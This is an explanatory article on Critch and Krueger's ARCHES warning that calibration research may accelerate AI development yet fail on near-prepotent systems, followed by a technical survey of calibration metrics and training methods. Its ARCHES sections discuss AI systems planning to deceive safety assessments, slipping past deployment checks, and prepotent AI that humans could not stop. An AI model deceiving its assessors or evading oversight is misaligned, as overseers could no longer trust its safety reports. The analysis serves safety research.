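# Side effects of calibration research: faster AI development before the methods work on near-prepotent systems

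## The warning and the ideas behind it

Calibration research is the branch of machine learning that tries to make AI systems state accurately how likely they are to be right. People who study the safety of advanced AI would like to use it to get a trustworthy probability that a powerful system is safe before anyone releases it. But in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) warned that calibration methods might speed up the development of AI and then fail on systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

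ARCHES describes twenty-nine research directions that might help humanity survive the arrival of powerful AI. Critch and Krueger sort them by how many people hand tasks to how many AI systems, and then by whether the work helps people understand, instruct or control a system. Direction 1, transparency, covers methods for inspecting or explaining what happens inside an AI system. Direction 2 is calibration. Both concern one person trying to understand one system. Most directions have an analogy from human life, a scenario in which the work helps prevent a catastrophe, some existing research to build on, and a passage headed "Consideration of side effects".

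Such passages were rare in computer science at the time. In *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, Critch blamed decades of grant applications in which researchers had to promise benefits and keep quiet about harms. He pointed to a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requiring authors to describe the possible negative impacts of their work as well as the positive ones. He and Krueger kept research directions with possible harmful effects on their list because removing them would have left a "very empty document". They see few side effects from work on corrigibility, the design of systems that accept correction and shutdown, beyond the usual danger that people trust a solution before testing it enough. For transparency and calibration, however, they describe how progress in the research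 could itself endanger humanity.

### What calibration means

Critch and Krueger explain calibration with the example of Bob, a salesman who sells Alice an investment and promises a 99% chance that it will double her money by the end of the year. Alice checks his earlier sales and finds that only 65% of the many investments he sold with "over a 95% chance of doubling" did double. Bob's stated confidence was more than thirty points above his success rate, so Alice ignores his figure. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If an AI system's knowledge database is well calibrated, about 90% of the statements to which it gives a probability between 89% and 91% should be true. Researchers average the gap between confidence and accuracy over many answers and call the result the calibration error.

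Alice then meets Charlie, who also promises a 99% chance but has no past sales for her to check. She asks how he arrived at the number, learns that he has done almost no market research, and concludes that he is probably badly calibrated too. A safety verdict on a new kind of powerful AI resembles Charlie's promise more than Bob's, because there is no long series of past releases of such systems to score it against. Critch and Krueger remark, when discussing formal verification (Direction 3), that one would not like to run the experiment of releasing a system to see whether it overthrows human society. People would then have to base their trust in the verdict largely on seeing how the system produced it. This may be one reason to treat calibration as part of the larger problem of transparency, as Critch and Krueger do.

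Perfectly accurate calibration may be impossible, because any model of the world gets something wrong. This leaves the questions of when a system can reliably achieve precise calibration and what it can do with the knowledge that its calibration is imperfect.

### Prepotent and near-prepotent systems

The danger that Critch and Krueger have in mind comes from what they call prepotent AI. A system is prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

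- **Impact.** It would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions included.
- **Unstoppability.** No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if every one of them agreed that they should. Diverting the change into another form does not count as stopping it.

Prepotence is a lower bar than superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A virus can destroy a large organism without being more intelligent than its host, because it only has to get past the immune system. Similarly, an AI system might become prepotent through a single strength, such as outdoing the world's best scientists and engineers combined, copying itself and consuming resources faster than people could react, or persuading nations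 to give up control of what they own. CHAI's announcement of the work, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive before it.

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if humans could not survive its deployment. Not every prepotent system would be misaligned, but they argue that one probably would be unless its developers took great care. Their reason is that people need very specific conditions of air, water, temperature and food, and most ways of transforming the Earth would destroy at least one of these.

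The warnings about transparency and calibration concern "near-prepotent" systems, but Critch and Krueger don't say how close to prepotence a system must be to count. Elsewhere they apply the term to autonomous systems that carry out more business transactions than governments can readily oversee, and to systems so sensitive that even the engineers who maintain them should perhaps not see all of the code. In Direction 26, they treat the capacities a research group would need to build a prepotent system as an open question, so the threshold for prepotence itself has not been measured either.

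For a safety method, "near-prepotent" makes most sense as a label for a system that developers must decide is safe or unsafe before they deploy it, because a mistake could soon be impossible to correct. The system may gain abilities after release that it lacked before. Critch and Krueger imagine one group's deployed system gaining a missing cognitive skill from an algorithm that another group has just published.

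The passage on calibration also singles out the ability to plan to deceive the people who assess the system. This ability and prepotence can occur separately. A system might plan to mislead its assessors while it is still far too weak to transform the Earth, in which case the trouble with confidence reports would begin well before the system was near-prepotent. A system that spread like a virus might be prepotent without planning anything.

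### What the reports were for

ARCHES explains the need for calibration through two mistakes developers can make. Critch and Krueger call the first unrecognized prepotence, in which developers deploy a system without realizing that it is prepotent or will become so. In the second, unrecognized misalignment, they deploy a system without realizing that humanity could not survive it. The two tend to occur together, because developers who misjudge what a system can do have also planned their safety work on false assumptions. A system may contribute to either mistake. If it can plan and reason about people, it might learn to get around the measures that keep dangerous systems from being deployed. Concealment can also arise without anything like intention. If developers keep rejecting systems that display dangerous abilities, the systems that remain may be those that do not display them.

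A calibrated confidence report gives a probability for an answer, an action or a safety verdict, and that probability should match the real success rate. Before releasing a system, developers would ask for the probability that it is aligned, or that it is not prepotent, and use that figure to decide whether to release it. To ask this, they would need precise definitions of alignment and prepotence.

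A running system could also shut down, act conservatively or request more human oversight when it reported low confidence that its decision agreed with human interests. A system in training could request human feedback where it was least certain, which would make better use of its human teachers' scarce time.

For this last use, Critch and Krueger say that better calibration already helps if it makes the choice of feedback better than random. Deciding whether to deploy a system that nobody could stop afterwards requires a far more reliable estimate. Calibration methods could therefore become good enough to improve training long before they were good enough to support that decision, and developers would have strong reason to use them in the meantime.

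### The warning in three claims

Critch and Krueger first give this warning about transparency tools. If these tools let engineers build much more complex systems than they otherwise could, but do not work on systems nearing prepotence, the tools would speed up AI development without making its most dangerous products safe. The result would be "a precarious situation for humanity".

The three-sentence passage on calibration refers back to the one on transparency. It repeats the risk that the methods might accelerate technology without working on near-prepotent systems. It adds that calibrated safety reports may be fundamentally harder to produce for a system that can plan to deceive the safety assessment, the procedure that decides whether a system is safe enough to train further or deploy. This could explain why the reports would fail, but not why better calibration would speed up development.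 The comparison with transparency supplies that explanation, since engineers who understand their systems better can build more complicated ones.

The warning contains three claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

1. **Speed-up.** Calibration methods make AI development faster than it would otherwise be.
2. **Limited reach.** The methods do not work on near-prepotent systems.
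3. **Net harm.** Together, these effects leave people worse off than if nobody had done the research.

If the methods sped up development and also worked on near-prepotent systems, dangerous systems would arrive sooner, but with a working check. If the methods didn't speed up development and didn't work on near-prepotent systems, the research would still be useful for weaker systems, and the main danger would be that people trusted the methods too far. Even showing that the methods sped up development and failed on near-prepotent systems would not establish that the research did net harm. Other research might have produced near-prepotent systems just as soon, and calibration might have prevented accidents with weaker systems or helped researchers develop a method that does work on stronger ones. Critch and Krueger call the outcome precarious, but they do not compare it with a world in which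 nobody did the research. Anyone using the warning to argue against a project would need to make that comparison.

The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can look for speed-up in how engineers use calibration today. Limited reach concerns systems at the edge of human control, so tests on weaker systems provide only indirect evidence about it. Net harm depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

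Critch and Krueger don't estimate how likely these side effects are. They describe them as possibilities that researchers should try to avoid, and say explicitly that they are not making a forecast. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he did not want to divide readers over how likely extinction is, and that someone who put the risk from AI at 1% and someone who put it at 30% should both find the exercise worthwhile. The two passages present a hypothesis but cite no case in which transparency or calibration research sped up AI development, or in which a system deceived its assessors, so evidence for it has to come from other sources.

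ARCHES raises similar worries about other research directions. A good theory of how reasoners behave with limited computing power (Direction 5) would speed up progress by sparing researchers many experiments, and Critch and Krueger say it is unclear whether this would lower or raise the overall risk. They see arranging AI systems in hierarchies with human supervisors (Direction 17) as a clear route to more capable AI, but it may not reduce the risk if institutions then leave too few humans in the hierarchy.

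For calibration, ARCHES suggests using other transparency techniques as a possible remedy, to detect whether a system is planning to deceive the safety assessment. Those techniques belong to Direction 1 and come under the same warning. If transparency tools in general don't work on near-prepotent systems, the remedy is likely to fail on the same systems as the confidence reports.

### Four other side effects

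Before discussing individual directions, Critch and Krueger list four side effects of all research that helps one human delegate to one AI system: racing, enfeeblement, misleading safety precedents and premature proliferation. The warning about calibration overlaps with these but is a separate point.

Racing means that competing institutions developing near-prepotent systems become more willing to deploy them because they now have a method for keeping a single system under control. Enfeeblement means that people hand over so many mental and physical tasks that their own abilities wither. Premature proliferation means that many such systems spread among many owners before anyone understands how the systems will interact. All three can result from a method that works exactly as its inventors intended. The calibration warning concerns a method that stops working when the stakes are highest,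 and the harm begins before that, during development.

The warning resembles the idea of misleading safety precedents. A method that works only on non-prepotent systems can create false security, because people may trust it on systems where it doesn't work. For example, switching off a faulty machine is a sound policy for simple devices, but it fails if society depends on the system to distribute food or if the system acts to prevent the shutdown. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a reader's account of all twenty-nine research directions on the forum LessWrong, names false security as the most common side effect in the work and does not include faster development in its list of common themes.

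Unlike false security, faster development can cause harm even when nobody is mistaken. Developers might know that their confidence reports are worthless for near-prepotent systems and still face such systems sooner, with no other check ready. The two harms can also combine. A system that has planned to deceive its assessors may receive a high probability of safety, and if the assessors believe that figure, they will deploy a system that calibration research helped developers build sooner.

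## How calibration is measured and improved

To measure calibration, researchers give a system many questions with known answers. For each question, they record how confident the system was and whether it was right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration as an exact match between confidence and success rate at every level of confidence.

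No test can check this directly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and a finite test will contain very few answers at each exact value. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, often ten of them, so that one bin might hold every answer with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, which is the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

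ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

ECE stands for expected calibration error. N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accₘ is their accuracy and confₘ is their average confidence.

Because calibration error is an average, it can stay low despite a rare but serious fault. If a system puts 1% of its answers in the top bin and all of them are wrong, they add only about 0.01 to the error. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any single bin. Other researchers use the root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight.

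The Brier score needs no bins. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, and it is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and aᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a system that gives every answer 50% confidence scores 0.25.

The Brier score mixes two different qualities, which a little algebra separates. Take a group of answers that all have confidence q, and suppose that a share p of them is right. The right answers each cost (1 − q)² and the wrong ones each cost q², so the average cost is

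p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right, (q − p)², is the calibration term, which is zero when confidence equals the success rate. The second, p(1 − p), is the refinement term. It is largest when half the answers in the group are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong. Adjusting q doesn't change it, so a system can lower it only by being right more often or by better separating the answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't.

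### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose System A gives 90% confidence on every question and is right on 70% of them. Its calibration error is 0.20. Its Brier score is 0.25, the sum of 0.04 for calibration and 0.21 for refinement. A system that answers "50%" every time gets the same score.

An engineer can fix the calibration by rescaling every 90% to 70%. This reduces the calibration error to zero and the Brier score to 0.21. But System A still gives every answer the same confidence, so a user can't tell which 30% of the answers are wrong.

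System B gives 95% confidence on half the questions and 45% on the other half, and it is right at exactly those rates. Its accuracy is also 70% and its calibration error also zero, but its Brier score is only 0.1475.

| System | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| A, rescaled to 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
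| B, 95% or 45% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.1475 | 0.1475 |

Unlike System A, System B has discrimination. Researchers often measure this separately with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. System A scores 0.5 both before and after the rescaling, which is no better than chance. System B scores about 0.80.

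Calibration alone isn't enough for safety verdicts, which also have to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. An assessor who gave every new AI system a 70% chance of being safe would be perfectly calibrated if 70% of them were safe, but those estimates wouldn't help anyone decide which systems to release.

### Rescaling confidence after training

The simplest way to improve calibration is to correct a system's confidence after training, without changing the system itself. Guo and colleagues made this approach popular in 2017, after finding that the neural networks of the time had become overconfident. They compared LeNet, an old five-layer image classifier, with a 110-layer ResNet on the same images. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

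Guo and colleagues attribute this to how such networks learn. Training rewards a network for giving high probability to the correct label, so even after it classifies nearly all of its training pictures correctly, it can improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one run, this late stage cut the error rate on new pictures from 29% to 27%, but the probabilities got worse. They also found that calibration error grew as they made networks deeper or wider, though they don't claim to have shown the cause.

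The correction they recommend is temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score for each possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling works on the raw scores:

1. Set aside some questions with known answers that the network did not see in training.
2. Run the network on them and keep its raw scores.
3. Divide all the scores by one positive number T, the temperature. A value above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together and so lowers the confidence.
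4. Choose the T that makes the known answers most probable, and use the same T from then on.

*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes the whole procedure as replacing each score z with z/T. If System A answered questions with two options, a temperature T of about 2.6 would lower its confidence from 90% to 70%.

The method takes little compute because it fits a single number. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it does not affect accuracy, because the highest score is still the highest after division. For the same reason, it can't give System A the discrimination of System B. With two options, rescaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence.

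Temperature scaling also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that future questions will resemble the ones set aside. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed. A temperature fitted on ordinary questions may therefore be wrong for unusual ones, and fitting a new temperature requires new questions with known answers.

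### Asking a model for its confidence

Language models made it possible to ask for confidence more directly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models from the AI company Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They obtained the models' confidence in three ways.

The first was multiple choice. The researchers showed a model a question with lettered options and read off the probability it gave to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with model size, and also when the researchers put a few solved examples before the question. But the format mattered a great deal, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse.

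For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model produce an answer, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They call the probability the model assigns to "true" P(True). The models tended to rate their own answers too favourably, but the ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones. The ratings became more useful when the researchers first showed the model several of its other answers to the same question.

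Finally, the researchers trained models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. The researchers call this probability P(IK), for "I know". A model trained this way on trivia could also distinguish, to some extent, the arithmetic and programming questions it would answer correctly from those it would not, but its probabilities on those subjects were badly calibrated.

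The result on size is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found for image classifiers, where larger networks were worse calibrated. Later training also affects calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that models seemed poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers steer the training. A simple change of temperature corrected most of the miscalibration on several tests.

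Reading off probabilities requires access to the model's internal scores, which the companies behind many leading models do not provide. Outside researchers now often ask the model to state its confidence instead, such as "75%". This works with any model that can answer a question, but the model generates the number like any other text, and ordinary training does not specifically reward accuracy in these numbers.

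### Rewarding calibrated confidence during training

A newer group of methods adds an incentive for calibration to training. Developers train today's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, largely by reinforcement learning, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong guess earns no less than declining to answer, so the training encourages confident guessing.

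Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward so that confidence counts. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model work through the problem, give an answer, analyse its own uncertainty and then state a confidence q. The reward is

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier penalty. A right answer with 60% confidence earns 0.84, and a wrong one with the same confidence costs 0.36. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns and costs nothing.

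The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. But a reward for good confidence might tempt a model to choose answers that are easy to be certain about, including answers that are certainly wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward does not have this flaw. The split of the Brier score shows why. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

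p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by setting q equal to p, which gives an expected score of p². Since p² grows with p, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Leaving out the reward for correctness would break this. A model trained on the Brier penalty alone could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence, and Damani and colleagues warn of this danger in two earlier methods that rewarded only calibration. Using a different proper scoring rule can also break it. The logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty for confident errors. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence has an expected reward of about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, has a reward of 0, so the model would learn to prefer the wrong answer.

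Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would face real uncertainty. The table compares their method with ordinary training on the same questions, and with the model before any such training. The last two columns are averages over six other tests not used in training.

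| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward behaves like a more extreme System A. Its accuracy was 63%, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it gave nearly 100% confidence to every answer. RLCR removed almost all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

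Most of the fall in the Brier score came from better calibration, as the model stopped being constantly overconfident. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and reported 62.1% confidence on every question would score about 0.235. RLCR reached 0.21, so the model also learned to distinguish some of its correct answers from its wrong ones, but this lowered the score by much less.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from prompting the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the model trained with the ordinary reward, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the uncertainty analysis from the RLCR model, its error rose to 0.09. They also trained a second model to judge the first model's answers. This did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but its error on the other tests was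 0.24, and it requires running two large models.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. A variant first trained on worked examples of uncertainty analysis reached 0.08, but its accuracy on subjects outside mathematics dropped to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model. Poorly designed training can therefore improve calibration while reducing ability.

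On unfamiliar tests, the RLCR model's error of 0.21 is about as large as System A's. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. Both results come from one small model. The training also needs reference answers to score every attempt, and these are scarce for safety verdicts on new kinds of AI.

### How well calibrated recent models are

Ordinary reasoning models are often overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions, asking for a numerical confidence in each answer. The models frequently gave more than 85% even when they were wrong.

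These models were well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, two older sets of exam-style questions on which they score very well. Their calibration was much worse on GPQA (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (obscure facts) and StrategyQA (questions that require several steps of reasoning).

Mei and colleagues argue that high accuracy hid the models' overconfidence. A model that reports about 90% confidence in every answer will look well calibrated on a test where it is right 88% of the time and badly calibrated on one where it is right 30% of the time. Consistent with this, each model's calibration error tended to rise as its accuracy fell across the five tests. The correlation was perfect for Gemini (−1) and weakest for Claude (−0.69), which was also the best calibrated of the four. Five tests per model are few for estimating a correlation, but it was negative for all four models.

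This result makes the models' confidence less useful as a warning, because their confidence was least reliable on hard questions, where people need a warning most.

In tests with o3-mini and Claude, longer reasoning raised accuracy on GPQA by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, where longer reasoning can't supply a missing fact, accuracy rose only slightly, calibration error rose much more, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

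Mei and colleagues also tried a second stage, in which they gave the earlier reasoning to a fresh session of the model and asked it to look for flaws before stating a new confidence level. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, particularly on SimpleQA, but worsened it for Claude.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) found overconfidence without using an answer key. The researchers arranged sixty policy debates between ten language models and privately asked each side, after every round, how likely it was to win. Since only one side can win, the two probabilities should add up to about 100%. The models' average confidence started at 72.9% and ended at 83.3%, after they had heard the opposing arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher.

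In a separate set of debates, each model faced a copy of itself, and the researchers told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. Average confidence still rose from 50% to 57.1% by the end. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which human college debaters were also overconfident, putting their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more from one debate to another. Debates also differ from factual tests, and these figures are not calibration errors as defined by the formula above.

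The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so they are several generations behind the frontier of late 2026. Their successors may be better or worse calibrated. Still, the studies show that models could reach very high accuracy on difficult tests without a matching improvement in how they reported their confidence.

### Whether calibration comes with capability

If calibration improved automatically as models became more capable, calibration research would have little to add. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether it does, as part of a large study of safety tests. The title is the paper's term for presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues were concerned that a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher score on a safety test as safety work.

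For most safety tests, Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of many language models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the main direction in which a set of scores varies. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions and hold conversations. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. They treated a correlation below 40% as low.

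They compared calibration with accuracy on the same test rather than with the general capability score. They also reversed the scales, so a positive correlation means that more accurate models are better calibrated.

For chat models on MMLU, capability had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score but only a 20.1% correlation with the root-mean-square calibration error. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. Whether calibration appears to improve with capability therefore depends on which of these two supposed measures of calibration is used.

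The refinement term explains the difference. A system that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and reports 90%. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09, so a ranking by Brier score would put the second far ahead simply because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend using calibration error to compare different models. They accept that the Brier score may be a fair test when researchers compare calibration methods on a single model, as Damani and colleagues did.

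The low correlation is less firm than the MMLU figure alone suggests. An appendix gives results for two further tests, PIQA, which covers everyday physical reasoning, and MedQA, which uses medical exam questions:

| Test | Brier score, chat models | Calibration error, chat models | Calibration error, chat models after temperature scaling | Calibration error, base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 95.5% | 20.1% | −8.2% | 2.5% |
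| PIQA | 99.2% | 47.9% | −7.0% | 31.9% |
| MedQA | 83.4% | 38.6% | 31.0% | 41.2% |

Two of the figures for calibration error lie above the 40% threshold that Ren and colleagues chose. The sample is also small, and eight of the 26 chat models belong to one family, Qwen-1.5, so the models are not independent. The safest reading is that the link between accuracy and calibration error is weak to moderate, and always much weaker than the link between accuracy and the Brier score. Temperature scaling further weakened the link between accuracy and calibration error in the chat models.

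Chat models were also worse calibrated than base models, with a root-mean-square calibration error 11.5% higher on average. Kadavath and colleagues saw worse calibration after RLHF, as did Damani and colleagues after reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward. The training that turns a text predictor into a useful product can damage calibration, so developers who want good confidence figures have to take extra steps to get them.

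Ren and colleagues place calibration among the safety areas with relatively low correlation with capabilities, but this does not settle whether calibration research speeds up AI development. Their study compares finished models and shows that a more capable model is not necessarily better calibrated. It does not test how giving engineers better calibration methods affects the pace of development. Temperature scaling, for example, leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, yet the corrected confidence might still help engineers save money or improve the next round of training.

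The low correlation lends some support to Critch and Krueger's warning. If larger models were always well calibrated, developers would get good calibration whether or not anyone studied it, and the research could hardly speed them up. Because larger models aren't always well calibrated, whatever developers gain from well-calibrated confidence depends at least partly on research into how to produce it.

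## How calibrated confidence could speed up AI development

Developers could use better confidence figures to speed up progress in at least four ways. They could sell systems that output "I don't know" instead of making expensive mistakes, use computation where it is most likely to help, train models without an answer key, and get more from each hour of human labelling. ARCHES recommends the last of these as a way to make AI safer.

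An engineer could test whether a gain comes from calibration or from discrimination by halving every confidence figure. The figures stay in the same order, so discrimination is unchanged, but a stated 90% becomes 45%, which ruins the calibration. A gain that remains after the halving comes from discrimination.

### Answering only when confident

In selective answering, a system gives an answer only if its confidence in it meets a threshold. Otherwise it abstains or passes the question to a person. This could make a product usable in fields such as medicine or accounting, where the harm from one wrong answer can outweigh the benefit of several right ones. Higher sales would help pay for the next model.

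Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to a customer, a wrong one is worth −9 and "I don't know" is worth 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected value of p − 9(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 0.9. The developer therefore has the system answer only when its stated confidence is at least 90%.

Systems A and B from the previous section are both right on 70% of questions. System A states 90% every time, so it answers everything and loses 2.0 per question (0.7 − 0.3 × 9). After an engineer rescales its confidence to 70%, it never answers and scores 0. System B answers only the half of the questions on which it states 95%. It averages 0.5 on those, or 0.25 across all questions.

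Calibration saves System A's customers from a large loss, but nobody would pay for a system that never answers. System B is worth buying because of its discrimination, though it also needs calibration. If it stated 99% and 91% instead of 95% and 45%, it would answer everything and lose 2.0 per question, as System A does without calibration. A developer with enough test questions could spot the problem and raise the threshold to 95%, but this amounts to calibrating the system by hand.

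How much each quality is worth depends on the cost of a mistake:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed | System A, stating 90% | System A, rescaled to 70% | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | 0 | 0.25 |

When mistakes have minor consequences, calibration adds nothing and discrimination (the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones) adds little. Better confidence estimates would therefore do the most to open up markets where mistakes have serious consequences.

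The thresholds in the table follow a rule that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes for testing language models. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The paper calls a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a model does not have to state a probability, and testers can check its behaviour by comparing its accuracy and error rate at several thresholds.

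Developers can also train models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to the usual training on right and wrong answers. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Changing the size of the reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false statements. The experiments didn't test how much more a developer could earn by selling a more cautious model.

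### Spending computation where it helps

A language model can often solve a hard problem more reliably by attempting it many times and taking the most common answer. This is expensive. With one small model, Qwen3-8B, raising accuracy on a mathematics competition from 68% to 82% took 511 extra attempts per problem and 100 million extra tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, cut this cost by abandoning attempts in which the model becomes unsure. Their method, DeepConf, needs no extra training and works as follows:

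1. The model makes 16 complete attempts at a problem. DeepConf scores each one by its least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens.
2. It sets a threshold that only the best 10% of these attempts would pass.
3. The model makes further attempts, and DeepConf stops any attempt as soon as its recent confidence falls below the threshold.
4. The surviving attempts vote on the answer, and more confident attempts get more weight. The process ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 attempts.

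The confidence of a single token comes from the probabilities of the k most likely candidates for that position:

C = −(1/k) × Σⱼ log pⱼ

C is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the other candidates' tiny probabilities have large negative logarithms. For example, C is about 2.7 for two candidates at 99% and 0.5%, and about 0.8 for two at 50% and 40%.

Fu and colleagues compared DeepConf with a plain vote among 512 attempts, using three models and four sets of competition problems. DeepConf used between 44% and 85% fewer tokens. Its accuracy was higher in eight of the twelve comparisons, the same in one and lower by less than a percentage point in three. The table shows five of the comparisons.

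| Model and competition | Tokens saved | Accuracy, plain vote | Accuracy, DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 84.7% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 64.4% | 69.8% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 55.7% | 93.3% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 76.2% | 92.8% | 92.0% |

These savings are relative to a method that generates a very large number of tokens. Even in the first row, DeepConf generated about 78 times as many tokens as a single attempt at each problem would have, and single attempts were already right 91.8% of the time. Part of the saving also came from ending the vote early once the attempts agreed, whereas the plain vote always used all 512 attempts. The tests are also small. HMMT 2025 has 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three percentage points.

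DeepConf's gain comes from discrimination, because it only has to rank attempts at the same problem. Its scores are not probabilities, and halving them all would also halve the threshold, so the same attempts would survive. But the ranking sometimes fails. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's attempts with the most confident endings, accuracy on HMMT 2025 fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. They attribute the drop to the model being overconfident on problems it gets wrong, and suggest better calibration as future work. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help, though, because it wouldn't change the ranking.

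Later work casts doubt on how much the details of this method matter. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined attempts at two easier mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH500. Of the attempts that reached an answer, 75% on GSM8K and 44% on MATH500 were shorter than 2,048 tokens. An attempt this short has no separate weakest stretch, so its score is its average confidence. Attempts at harder problems are longer, so the method has more stretches to compare. DeepSeek-8B's attempts at HMMT 2025 averaged about 29,000 tokens, by Fu and colleagues' count.

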